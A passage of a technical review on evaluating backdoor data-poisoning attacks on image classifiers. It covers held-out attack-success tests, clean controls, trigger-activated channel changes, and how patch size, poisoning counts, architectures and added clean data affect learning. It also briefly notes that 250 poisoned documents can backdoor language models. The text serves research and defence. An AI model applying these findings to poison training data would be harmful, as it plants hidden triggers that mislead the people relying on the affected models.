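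Classifying the poisoned training images again with the patch removed gives further evidence. A model that relies on the patch should now predict the correct class, whereas a model that memorised a particular dog with the label "cat" may still predict "cat". This test is most useful when the stamped images replaced their originals. If the originals also stayed in the training set, the model was trained on each dog with both labels and had to use the patch to tell the two copies apart.

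These checks don't work well for clean-label poisoning. The model can classify a stamped cat as "cat" without memorising the image or using the patch, so it is almost guaranteed to succeed on the poisoned training images. Deciding whether it learned the backdoor therefore requires testing it on stamped, held-out images from other classes.

Khaddaj and colleagues carried out a much larger version of the held-out test. They put a small red square on a random 1% of CIFAR-10 training images, changed the labels to class 0, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Each half contained a different number of poisoned images. For each poisoned image, they then looked only at models that had not trained on it. This gives an output function

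$$g(k)=\text{average output on left-out stamped images, with } k \text{ stamped images in training}$$

where the output is the margin, a measure of how strongly the model favours the image's assigned label over the other classes. The margin for stamped images rose steadily with k, while the margin for clean images stayed the same. Memorisation cannot explain the rise, since none of these models had seen the image in question.

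Here, g(0) is the result for a clean control, and g(M) − g(0) is the effect of M poisoned images. The margin also detects partial learning that ASR misses. For example, a patch can raise the target class from a distant fifth to a close second on every image while ASR stays at zero.

### How quickly the network fits the poison

The training loss also offers evidence. Li and colleagues found that the loss on poisoned images fell early, and even faster at higher poisoning rates. They explain this by the patch and its constant label forming an easier pattern than anything in the clean data. A network would probably need much longer to memorise 5,000 false labels separately, so an early fall in the loss suggests that it has learned one rule linking the patch to the label.

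A slower fall in loss does not rule out a backdoor. Three of Li and colleagues' nine attacks took more than two passes through the data to approach zero loss: SIG, which overlays a wave pattern, and two attacks that work on the network's internal features. These three had the lowest ASRs, which is consistent with the claim by Li and colleagues that networks fit stronger attacks faster. But two of those ASRs were above 99%, and the third was 88.5%.

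Loss is a poor way to identify individual poisoned images. The loss curves are averages, and some poisoned images keep a high loss. After about 20 passes, many clean images also have a low loss. To prevent some attacks, filtering would have to remove nearly all the poisoned images, since two of these attacks worked with only 50 or 100.

Li and colleagues therefore changed the training. Whenever an image's loss fell below 0.5, the algorithm raised it again, which kept the loss on clean images from falling as low as the loss on poisoned ones. After 20 passes through the data, they set aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss, and later trained the network to stop predicting the labels attached to those images. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, ASR was 3.0%, compared with 100% after ordinary training, and clean accuracy was slightly higher.

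Unlearning about 500 images also removed the response to the trigger on test images, as expected if they all shared one rule. However, Li and colleagues used data augmentation, which hinders backdoors, only in the defended runs, so it may have contributed to the effect.

### Trigger-activated change

With access to the network's internals, an evaluator can measure which parts of it react to the patch. Convolutional networks process an image through layers of *channels*, each of which produces a map of where it finds a certain pattern. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, define the trigger-activated change (TAC) of channel k in layer l as

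$$\mathrm{TAC}_k^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\left\lVert F_k^{(l)}(x)-F_k^{(l)}(T(x))\right\rVert_2$$

Here D is a set of test images, F is the channel's output, and T adds the trigger. The double bars denote the size of the difference between the two outputs. In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, some layers had a few channels with a far higher TAC than the rest.

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, use a signed version, the average of the triggered activation minus the plain one. If the trigger raises a neuron by 2 on half the images and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the signed average is 0, while Zheng and colleagues' version gives 2. But the signed version shows the direction of the change, which Iwahana and colleagues use in the layer just before the final classification.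 They approximate a triggered image's representation by adding the average shift to that of a plain image. An evaluator who knows the trigger can check whether that single shift is enough to make the model assign plain images to the target class.

A large TAC doesn't prove that there is a backdoor, because a bright patch also changes activations in a clean network. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* therefore divides each channel's TAC by the TAC of the same channel in a clean reference model. If the trigger shifts a channel by 6 in the poisoned model and by 2 in the clean one, the ratio is 3. This applies the two-model comparison inside the network. However, channel 40 in one network may not respond to the same features as channel 40 in another, so averages over a layer are safer than single-channel ratios, which may compare unrelated things.

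TAC does not track ASR closely either. These are results from the same study for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with TAC taken from the last convolutional layer.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | ASR | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5% | 100% | 3.90 |
| BadNets | 0.3% | 100% | 8.03 |
| Narcissus | 0.3% | 98.9% | 2.15 |
| Adap-Patch | 5% | 30.1% | 6.44 |

The two BadNets models have the same ASR, but one has twice the TAC of the other. Adap-Patch has three times the TAC of Narcissus and less than a third of its ASR. TAC also varies by about 17% when a model is retrained with a new seed (the median coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean).

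Removing channels gives stronger evidence. If removing a few channels with high TAC eliminates the response to the trigger but leaves clean accuracy intact, the backdoor depended on those channels. Zheng and colleagues instead removed channels whose weights allow an unusually strong response to changes in the input, a property that correlated with TAC. ASR fell sharply with little loss of clean accuracy. They chose channels by their weights because computing TAC requires the trigger, which a defender normally doesn't have.

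### Spare capacity as an explanation

Manoj and Blum study when a backdoor is possible at all. In their analysis, this depends on memorization capacity, the number of extra sets of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in any way without changing how it labels natural data.

"Memorization" is a slightly confusing word here. For a backdoor, the relevant images are all stamped images from outside the target class, and a classifier that gives them all one label has learned the general rule rather than stored individual training images.

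Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor is possible when the capacity for sets of this kind is at least 1, and impossible when it is 0. The proof assumes two classes, a patch that does not change the true label, and a learner that picks a classifier with no errors on the training data. The capacity is 0, for example, for a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin when natural data fill a solid convex region around the origin. Any change to the boundary then changes some predictions on natural data, so the classifier cannot learn a backdoor without making errors on that data.

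Their one experiment does not test this account. They poison varying shares of MNIST and examine whether adversarial training (training on worst-case alterations of each image) reveals the poison.

Other results suggest that capacity explains little about which attacks succeed on modern networks. With 0.3% of Imagenette poisoned, the same architecture learned the BadNets patch but not Adap-Patch, although it evidently had the capacity to learn a patch rule. This is consistent with the theorem, which also requires enough poisoned examples, but it means that spare capacity is not evidence that a particular training run learned the backdoor. The theory is also consistent with the alternative triggers that Sun and colleagues found, because it doesn't constrain the classifier's outputs on other patches, but it doesn't predict them.

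### Backdoors and natural features

Khaddaj and colleagues question whether backdoors are distinct from natural features. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat images in ImageNet and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to other images then pushed the trained model towards "cat". The training images look plausible, and hats are common in photographs. They also note that some triggers work without poisoned data. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a normally trained model predict "tennis ball", and earlier work found that antlers do the same for "deer" on CIFAR-10. They conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature.

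This argument is convincing for someone who has only a dataset and doesn't know which images an attacker has altered. An evaluator who planted the poison knows which images to leave out when training a clean control. That control would respond to the tennis ball just as the poisoned model does, so the evaluator would not attribute the response to the poison. A control trained without the pasted hats should respond to hats less, and the evaluator would attribute the difference to the poison, however natural the pictures look. The comparison therefore lets the evaluator establish that these particular images taught the model this response.

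For people without that knowledge, Khaddaj and colleagues propose the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define strength as the gain from one more example:

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

They tested the assumption in eight settings on CIFAR-10, using estimated strength to separate poisoned from clean training images. They measured the separation by AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned image ranks above a random clean one, so guessing would score 50%. Seven settings scored between 97.0% and 99.9%. The other, a dirty-label attack with a 5% poisoning rate, scored 60.9%.

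In that setting, half the data contained so many poisoned images that adding more no longer changed the trained models' output. The estimated strength was therefore about zero, even though the attack worked very well. Training on 30% of the data instead raised the score to 99.3%. The fix is reasonable, but Khaddaj and colleagues could tell it was needed because they knew which images were poisoned, and a defender would not know that.

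Their theoretical argument has the same gap. If g rises from a low value to a high one, it must be steep somewhere, but not necessarily at the poison count where someone measures it. A flat curve can therefore mean either that the model ignores the trigger or that it has already learned it completely, and an evaluator can tell which from the curve's height.

### High, middling and near-zero success rates

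If a model's held-out ASR is 95% and the clean control's is 3%, we can conclude that the model learned a rule from the poisoned data that works on new images with this trigger. This doesn't show that only this trigger works, or that another training run would produce the same rule.

A middling ASR can be equally good evidence that the model learned something. In the worked example, 62% against 3% leaves little doubt that it did, but doesn't show what it learned. The backdoor may work on nearly every image from six source classes and almost none from the other three, or it may bring every image close to the decision boundary and push 62% of them across. A breakdown by source class and the distribution of margins can distinguish these cases.

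When ASR is near zero over non-target images and matches the control, the model has no working backdoor for that test trigger. The poison may still have had some effect, such as shifting the margins or causing the model to memorise training images, and a stronger version of the trigger might work. Internal measurements such as TAC can help. On Imagenette, BppAttack, which alters an image by reducing its range of colours, had an ASR of 73.6% and a TAC of 59.2 at a poisoning rate of 5%. At 0.3%, they were 1.02% and 0.394. The simplest explanation is that the second model never learned the backdoor. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* warns against mistaking such a failure for stealth. This confusion also affects tests of detectors.

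The study checked whether failed attacks affected its conclusions by repeating its rankings without models whose attack success rate (ASR) was below 60%, which removed 15 of its 76 configurations, and again without those below 80%, which removed 25. The attack that left the smallest traces in each of three categories (the image, the internal features and the weights) stayed the same, but at 80% two of the three top-ranked attacks were each ranked on a single remaining configuration.

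Using two cut-offs is a sensible check on the rankings, but neither marks the point at which a model has learned a backdoor. WaNet's ASR on CIFAR-10 ranged from 63.6% to 99.8% over five seeds, so whether it passes an 80% cut-off depends on the seed. A fixed cut-off also takes no account of the clean control's score. A model with an ASR of 85% passes both cut-offs even if its control scores 80%. A model with an ASR of 40% fails both even if its control scores 0.5%, although that result is much better evidence that the network learned something from the poison.

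## How the poisoned data and the model affect learning

To measure learnability, an evaluator changes one factor in the poisoned data or the training, retrains the network and measures ASR again. Repeating this for several values of the factor gives a curve of ASR against that factor.

1. Choose the factor to vary, such as the poison count, the patch size or the network, and hold everything else fixed.
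2. Build a poisoned training set for each value.
3. Train several networks per value with different seeds, because ASR can differ a lot between runs with identical settings.
4. Stamp the same held-out images each time and plot average ASR against the factor, with the clean control's score as the floor.

Attack success typically starts near the floor, climbs as the number of poisoned images increases, and flattens near 100%. For Chen and colleagues' black-framed glasses, 57 poisoned images were at the bottom of the climb and 577 were near the top. Differences between triggers or networks are visible only on the climb. If two networks both reach 100% at a poisoning rate of 5%, that result doesn't show which one learns the trigger more readily, so the evaluator has to test lower rates.

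### Patch size, position and colour

Abad and colleagues took four networks already trained on ImageNet photographs (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) and adapted them to MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet by transfer learning, which keeps most of the old weights and retrains the rest on the new task. They used poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2%. For triggers, they used black, white or green square patches with sides of 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width, placed in one of the four corners or the middle. They trained each combination of network, dataset, poisoning rate and trigger five times.

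The paper reports 11,120 backdoored models, but its description implies 9,920. The full grid has 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 5 = 10,800 models, and 320 more cover two attacks that don't use patches. However, the paper also states that the green patch appeared only on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, because MNIST is greyscale, which removes 1,200 models. The error doesn't change the results, but anyone reusing the grid should know that it has only two patch colours for MNIST.

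Patch size had the clearest effect. With a black patch in the bottom right corner and a 1% poisoning rate, ResNet's ASR rose from 40% to over 90% when the side of the patch grew from 6% to 8%, which increases its area by 78%. GoogLeNet's ASR rose from around 10% to over 80% with a larger black patch in the top right corner. AlexNet on MNIST did not respond to the two smaller patches but reached up to 80% with the largest. The largest patch covers only 0.64% of the image and hides very little in a corner, so most of the rise probably comes from better learning of the trigger.

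Abad and colleagues conclude that patch size matters more than the poisoning rate. The comparison is reasonably fair because both ranges are fourfold. The rate went from 0.5% to 2%, and the patch's side went from 4% to 8%, which quadruples its area. But the effect of the rate depended on patch size. Raising the rate could increase ASR drastically with a small patch, but made almost no difference with a large one because ASR was already close to its ceiling. The rate might well have mattered more than patch size if the study had started at 0.05% instead of 0.5%.

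The best patch position depended on the dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, small patches worked about equally well in every corner, but in the middle of the image most networks stayed at around 10% until the patch reached 8%. On Tiny ImageNet, patches in the middle worked and patches in the corners failed on all four networks, apart from a large green patch that reached up to 40%. Abad and colleagues suggest this is because objects in Tiny ImageNet are less centred than in the other two datasets. They didn't test the idea, for example by cropping the photographs around their objects, and it isn't obvious why off-centre objects would make a corner patch so hard to learn.

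Black patches in the corners of MNIST images had a low ASR because those corners are already black. The patch leaves the image almost unchanged, so the poisoned images are digits with wrong labels and no trigger to learn. On CIFAR-10, colour had a large effect. With a 4% patch and a 0.5% poisoning rate, GoogLeNet's ASR was about 10% for a black patch in the top right and almost 90% for a white patch in the bottom left. These patches differ in corner as well as colour, but the paper reports the same contrast for small patches when both colours are in the top right.

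The two attacks without patches needed more poison. SSBA, which hides a faint pattern that differs from image to image, reached at most 50% at the 0.5% rate and 90% at the 2% rate. WaNet, which warps the image, reached at most 12% at the 0.5% rate and 59% at the 2% rate. The patch reached 99% at the 2% rate.

### Which layers can change

VGG learned the patch most readily of the four networks in most settings, and AlexNet least readily. Abad and colleagues attribute this mainly to capacity, since VGG has the most neurons. They suspect that AlexNet's dropout layers, which switch off random neurons during training, also contributed, but they aren't sure.

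A simpler explanation for AlexNet's near-zero ASR may be that little of the network was free to change, rather than anything special about its architecture. In the other three networks, training could change the last layer and the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals throughout the network. AlexNet has no batch normalisation. When Abad and colleagues froze everything except its last layer, its ASR was nearly 0%. It began to learn the trigger only once they unfroze all three of its fully connected layers, which is the setting they used for the main experiments.

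The paper's first listed finding is that a backdoor is easier to plant when a network trains from scratch, but no network in the study was trained that way. The claim extrapolates from AlexNet, whose ASR rose as more layers became trainable. The extrapolation is plausible and fits Seddik and Seddik's finding that networks with adaptable features need a weaker trigger, but a direct test would train the same network both ways on the same poisoned data.

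### Comparing architectures

In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned pre-trained networks on poisoned data and then on clean data. They used CIFAR-10 and 4,242 photographs of five kinds of flower. The networks were ResNet-50, NasNet (an architecture found by automated search) and NasNet-Mobile, a smaller version of NasNet. Each figure below is the attack success rate (ASR) for a black-square trigger, averaged over runs that each targeted a different class.

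| Network | Flowers, after poisoning (%) | Flowers, after clean training (%) | CIFAR-10, after poisoning (%) | CIFAR-10, after clean training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75 | 8 | 74 | 4 |
| NasNet | 65 | 18 | 74 | 9 |
| NasNet-Mobile | 33 | 5 | 67 | 5 |

NasNet-Mobile looks far more resistant than the others on flowers, but only slightly more resistant on CIFAR-10. A ranking of architectures on one dataset therefore doesn't hold for another. Each run ended when validation accuracy stopped improving, which took an average of about 15 passes through the data for ResNet-50 and 27 for NasNet-Mobile, so the table compares combinations of architecture and training length.

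Truong and colleagues define the poisoning rate as the share of the target class that poisoned images replace, so their rates need converting before they can be compared with those in other studies. Their usual 10% is about 2% of all training images for flowers and 1% for CIFAR-10.

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* compares newer architectures on CIFAR-10. ResNet18 and VGG16 are convolutional networks, and ViT-Small is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square tiles and relates them to one another. The ASRs for five of the attacks, all at a 5% poisoning rate, were as follows.

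| Attack | ResNet18 (%) | VGG16 (%) | ViT-Small (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| WaNet (warping) | 98.5 | 99.4 | 22.1 |
| BppAttack (fewer colours) | 99.8 | 59.5 | 3.5 |
| Adap-Patch | 30.1 | 28.7 | 23.4 |
| Adap-Blend | 53.9 | 64.6 | 83.5 |

The transformer learned the patch completely but mostly failed to learn the warp. This may be because it was a much weaker classifier, rather than because transformers resist subtle triggers. Its clean accuracy was 80.6%, compared with 94.7% for ResNet18. A network that has learned less about ordinary images may also have learned less about faint distortions, and a better-trained transformer might close the gap. All three networks are at the ceiling in the top row, so those results don't show whether a transformer needs more poisoned images than a ResNet to learn a patch.

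Classifiers other than neural networks can also learn the patch. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) tested three older kinds of model: logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which both add up weighted pixel values, and a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees. Each model was trained on 8,000 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, with a white 3×3 square stamped in the bottom right corner of 5%, 10% or 20% of them. ASR over non-target images was between 96.7% and 100% in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and poisoning rate, and no model lost more than 3.3 points of clean accuracy.

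Manoj and Blum's analysis of linear classifiers would suggest this, because the dark corner of an MNIST image gives a linear model a direction for the trigger that clean images don't use. The trigger stands out even more because Khan and Abusaqer standardised the pixels for the two linear models, subtracting each pixel's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If a corner pixel is white in the 5% of images with the trigger and black in the rest, its standard deviation is about 0.22, and the trigger's value is more than four standard deviations above the average. At lower poisoning rates, the value would be even higher.

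The results are less useful for comparing the three models. Even at the lowest poisoning rate, about 400 images, every model scored close to the ceiling, so the curves are flat. The study also used a single seed and didn't report how often clean models assign stamped images to the target class. The scores are so high that this missing control barely weakens the conclusion that the models learned the trigger.

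### Regularisation and later clean training

Regularisation is any change to training that discourages a network from fitting its data too closely. Truong and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on poisoned flower images without regularisation and with each of four regularisation methods, 50 times per setting.

- *Logit squeezing* keeps the network's raw output scores small.
- *Contrastive loss* pulls the internal representations of images from the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.
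- *Soft nearest neighbours loss* adds a penalty that depends on which images lie close together inside the network.
- *Manifold Mixup* trains on blends of two images' internal representations, with blended labels.

The soft nearest neighbours loss had the largest effect, lowering average ASR from 82% to 51%. Logit squeezing and contrastive loss lowered it less, and Manifold Mixup didn't lower it. Accuracy on clean images barely changed with any of them. ASR also varied most across the runs with the soft nearest neighbours loss.

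The target class also affected how well models learned the backdoor, but it had little effect on clean accuracy. "Rose" and "truck" were the hardest targets in the two datasets. Many studies attack only one class, which may be an easy or a hard target.

The clean training columns in the table above show results after further training each poisoned network on a set of trusted images a quarter the size of the poisoned set. ASR fell to between 4% and 18%, while clean accuracy hardly changed. Truong and colleagues conclude that a few passes through clean data make such backdoors ineffective, which is true of most of the combinations. It is harder to tell whether the backdoor is gone, because they report no ASR for clean control models.

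On CIFAR-10, a model's clean accuracy gives a rough estimate of the ASR to expect without a backdoor. ResNet-50 classified 74% of clean images correctly, so if its errors were spread evenly, each of the nine wrong classes would receive about 3% of the images. Its ASR of 4% is barely above that. NasNet had a clean accuracy of 93%, which gives an estimate of about 0.8%, and its ASR of 9% is well above it. Some of NasNet's backdoor probably survived, unless the black square itself causes errors in favour of the target class. NasNet also still assigned 18% of stamped flower images to the target class, which suggests the same.

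An ASR therefore depends on when it is measured. For the same poisoned data, a study that measures it right after poisoned training can report a very different number from one that measures it after clean fine-tuning.

### Whether the count or the rate matters

Most sweeps over the poisoning rate keep the size of the training set fixed, so the number of poisoned images rises with the rate, and the evaluator can't separate their effects. To separate them, the evaluator can keep the poisoned images fixed and add clean ones, which lowers the rate without changing the number of poisoned images, or add both poisoned and clean images in proportion, which raises that number without changing the rate.

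Comparing datasets of different sizes roughly approximates the second. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* reports these results for the BadNets patch on ResNet18. The counts are based on the standard training set sizes.

| Dataset | Training images | Poisoned images at 0.3% | ASR at 0.3% | ASR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 150 | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 150 | 99.8% | 100% |
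| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 300 | 94.0% | 100% |
| Imagenette | about 9,500 | about 28 | 86.7% | 100% |

Poisoning 0.3% of the training data was less effective on Imagenette than on CIFAR-10, but that rate amounts to only about 28 images in Imagenette, compared with 150 in CIFAR-10. An ASR of 86.7% from 28 images is arguably the more impressive result. The number of poisoned images doesn't fully explain the differences, since 300 images on Tiny ImageNet had less effect than 150 on CIFAR-10. The datasets also differ in image size and number of classes, so the table doesn't show how much each factor matters.

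Adding more poisoned data doesn't always make an attack more successful. In the same study, the ASR of Adap-Patch on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.2% at a 0.3% poisoning rate to 30.1% at 5%. On CIFAR-100 the pattern was reversed, with ASR rising from 3.0% to 66.7%. Adap-Patch weakens the link between trigger and target class so that poisoned images blend in with clean ones, which may make its results erratic. Without repeated runs at each rate, some of the reversal could also be chance.

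Which images carry the trigger can matter as much as how many do. Truong and colleagues compared poisoning images from one class with poisoning the same total number spread across all the non-target classes. With the black square on flowers, ResNet-50's ASR was 54% with one source class and 72% with several, and NasNet's was 37% and 71%. They suggest that a network picks up the trigger more easily when it appears on many kinds of image that all have the same label. If the test images came from all the non-target classes, as the set-up implies, the gap also has a simpler explanation, because networks poisoned with one source class were also tested on kinds of flower they had never seen with the trigger.

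At the other extreme of scale, Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked models that learn from images with captions instead of class labels. Such a model has one network for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Training makes the embeddings of an image and its own caption similar, and those of mismatched pairs dissimilar. To classify a picture, the model compares its embedding with those of descriptions such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest. Because an attacker has no labels to assign, Carlini and Terzis put a small checkerboard patch on various images and paired them with captions that mention the target class.

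With 300 poisoned pairs among 3 million, a rate of 0.01%, the patch had an ASR of 50%. That rate is a thirtieth of the lower rate in the table above, but the number of poisoned examples is similar or higher. This only weakly supports the idea that the number matters more than the rate, because the models and training differ so much.

Measuring this was expensive. Each model can hold only one backdoor of this kind, and Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models per setting, at a cost of around 10,000 hours of GPU time for three poisoning rates. For their further experiments they therefore introduced a more stable measure, the *backdoor z-score*, which compares how similar the model finds pairs of images with and without the patch:

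$$z=\frac{\text{mean similarity of triggered pairs}-\text{mean similarity of plain pairs}}{\text{standard deviation over plain pairs}}$$

If the model has learned to respond to the patch, two unrelated pictures that both carry it will have similar embeddings. In one poisoned model, the average similarity was 0.78 for triggered pairs and 0.1 for natural images, a difference of about five standard deviations. This z-score can detect a partly learned backdoor before it changes any classifications, but it doesn't show whether triggered images end up near the target class. A shared patch can also make two pictures' embeddings more similar in a clean model, so the z-score, like ASR, needs a clean control.

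Carlini and Terzis varied the dataset size for a related attack, which makes a model misclassify one particular image without a trigger. The attack succeeded 40% of the time with 3 poisoned pairs out of 3 million, and 20% of the time with 15 out of 15 million. They conclude that the larger dataset isn't much harder to poison. But the success rate halved even though the poisoned fraction was the same and there were five times as many poisoned pairs, so neither the number nor the fraction of poisoned pairs predicts the attack's success across these two datasets.

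The best-known evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters, rather than their share of the data, comes from language models. Anthropic, working with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on more clean text, so poisoned documents made up a smaller share of their data, but the number needed stayed nearly constant. Manoj and Blum's bound is similar in that it contains no term for the size of the clean dataset. Neither result establishes that a fixed number of stamped images would be enough to backdoor an image classifier regardless of its size.

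### Clean data that create a backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which clean data make the poison work, whereas on all the accounts above, extra clean data either dilute the poison or make no difference. Most of their experiments use language models, but one uses MNIST.

They first trained a small, fully connected network on 30,000 ordinary digits, to about 97% accuracy. Then they trained it for another 1,500 steps, with 64 images per step, on a mixture of three groups.

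- The poisoned images were 500 digits from 0 to 4, each with a white 3×3 patch in the bottom right corner and the label 7.
- Another 2,000 images showed the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, with correct labels and without the trigger.
- The clean images were digits from 0 to 4 without the trigger, correctly labelled. Their number varied from none to 9,000.

Half of the unpoisoned images had a white patch in the bottom *left* corner, so the network couldn't classify them all correctly by treating every patch as a sign of a 7. The main test used the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which never carried the trigger in training. The figures for 0 and 9,000 clean images are averages over 20 training runs.

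| Test images | No clean 0–4 images | 9,000 clean 0–4 images |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 8, 9 with trigger, classified as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |
| 5, 6, 8, 9 without trigger, classified as 7 | at most 0.3% | at most 0.3% |
| 0–4 with trigger, classified as 7 | nearly all | nearly all |
| 0–4 without trigger, classified as 7 | 83.5% | few |

The same 500 poisoned images produced a weak response to the trigger on other digits in one training set and a strong one in another. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, because when Clarke and colleagues instead added 9,000 more correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, ASR on those digits was only 6.2%.

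The last two rows show what happened. Without clean examples of 0 to 4, every such digit in the second stage of training had the label 7, so the network could fit the poisoned images by classifying all digits from 0 to 4 as 7, without using the patch. An evaluator who tested only stamped digits from 0 to 4 would have found a nearly perfect ASR and might have reported a backdoor, although the network gave the same answer to most of those digits without the patch. When the training data included correctly labelled examples of 0 to 4, that rule no longer fitted, because only the patch distinguished the digits from 0 to 4 that were labelled 7. The network then applied the patch rule even to digits that the attacker had not poisoned.

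Clarke and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. Suppose that the poisoned examples show a behaviour of strength θ, and that the model can attribute it to the task (here, the kind of digit) or to the trigger. Call these two contributions b_task and b_trig. Leaving out random noise, the fit minimises

$$n_p(\theta-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{trig}})^2+(a+q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}}^2+c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

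where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The constants a and c are the penalties on the two explanations, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task without the trigger. The model assumes that a is much smaller than c. A network represents the general kind of input more strongly than a small trigger, so a slight change in its weights is enough to attach the behaviour to the task.

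In this expression, clean examples act exactly like an extra penalty on the task explanation. Each of them shows the task without the behaviour, so attributing the behaviour to the task now costs something. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the share of the behaviour that the model attributes to the trigger:

$$L=\frac{b_{\text{trig}}}{\theta}=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

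With the paper's illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 0.03 without clean examples and about 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching ones. More clean data can raise L only to 0.77, because the term c/n_p depends only on the number of poisoned examples. If there are too few of these, L stays low however much clean data there is. Unrelated clean data (q = 0) have no effect, much like the additional 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. If the total number of examples is fixed, L is highest when at most half of them are poisoned and close to zero when all of them are.

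The formula reproduces the shape of the results but doesn't fully explain how networks learn. It predicts that a network trained only on poisoned examples never learns the trigger, however many there are, but one of the paper's language models did learn it from 50,000 poisoned examples alone. The formula also doesn't account for the training algorithm. In the language-model experiments, AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, produced a behaviour tied to the trigger, but plain gradient descent didn't. In 2020, Truong and colleagues had already listed the choice of optimiser as an untested factor.

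Adding clean data can still weaken the backdoor in the same MNIST experiment. With 50 poisoned digits instead of 500, ASR on the unpoisoned kinds of digit fell from 13.0% to 9.3% as the number of clean digits rose from 5,000 to 9,000. Clarke and colleagues point out that a training step then contained less than half a poisoned image on average. So low a rate doesn't always prevent learning, because Carlini and Terzis's models were trained on only about one poisoned pair in every ten steps and still learned the patch half the time. The number of times each poisoned example is repeated may matter more. Clarke and colleagues fixed the number of training steps, so each poisoned digit came up about 14 times with 5,000 clean digits and 9 times with 9,000, while Carlini and Terzis went through their data 30 times. Adding clean data changes either the length of training or the number of times each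 poisoned image is used, and a paper should report which.

In the standard attack on a dataset like CIFAR-10, the poisoned images are a small minority, and thousands of clean images from the same classes already provide the contrast, so adding more clean images would probably change little. Adding them matters when poisoned images make up most of the training examples of some class, as can happen in fine-tuning on a small dataset, or when someone tests a suspicious batch of images by training on that batch alone. In such a test, the 500 stamped digits would have looked almost harmless on 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, but if the batch were then mixed with ordinary data, the network would have classified six times as many of those digits as 7s.

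## Testing the trigger on changed images

The standard test stamps the attacker's patch on every held-out image, in the same position and colours as in training, so it measures ASR under a single condition. A score of 100% doesn't show how the model responds when the patch is three pixels further left, when a website has compressed the image, or when the patch is a real sticker photographed from across the road.

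To measure other conditions, the evaluator keeps the trained model fixed and changes only the test images.

1. Choose a change and a range of strengths that starts at zero, such as shifting the patch by 0 to 8 pixels, or rotating the image by 0 to 45 degrees. Resizing, dimming, blurring and compression work the same way.
2. Stamp the trigger on the held-out images from outside the target class, then apply the change. If the change concerns only the patch, such as a new position or colour, alter the patch before stamping it.
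3. Apply the same change to unstamped copies of the test images.
4. Run the poisoned model and a clean control on both sets at every strength.
5. Plot ASR and clean accuracy against the strength of the change.

Each point on the ASR curve comes from the usual formula, with the changed image C_s(T(x)) in place of T(x), where C_s is a change of strength s. The value at s = 0 is the ordinary ASR. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) defines an attack's "transformation robustness" in essentially this way. If the change is random, as with noise, the evaluator should average over several draws.

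When the trigger is a real object, the evaluator photographs the same scenes with and without it. *CIS-BA* (2025), a study of backdoors in object detection (finding and labelling each object in a picture), lists lighting, viewing angle and distance as the main factors and uses test videos with increasingly severe disturbances. Several of these factors usually change at once between photographs, so a digital test is better for finding which one stops the backdoor from working.

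### Why a network may tie the patch to one place

A patch trigger need not work everywhere in an image, even though a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, show that these networks can learn where something is in an image. At the edge of an image, part of a filter extends beyond the picture, and many networks fill the missing pixels with zeros. This changes the filter's output near the border, which gives the network information about position. In their simplest test, a network with one convolutional layer and a single 5×5 filter learned to tell perfectly whether a small picture was at the top left or the bottom right of a black background. A ResNet-18 could still do this with a 128-pixel border around the scene. CIFAR-10 images are small enough that every pixel is well within that distance of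 an edge, at most 16 pixels away.

If every poisoned image has the patch in the same place, a network can learn either "a patch at these pixels means t" or "a patch anywhere means t", because both rules fit the training data equally well. Similarly, if the patch always has the same brightness, the network can learn a rule that requires that brightness or one that doesn't.

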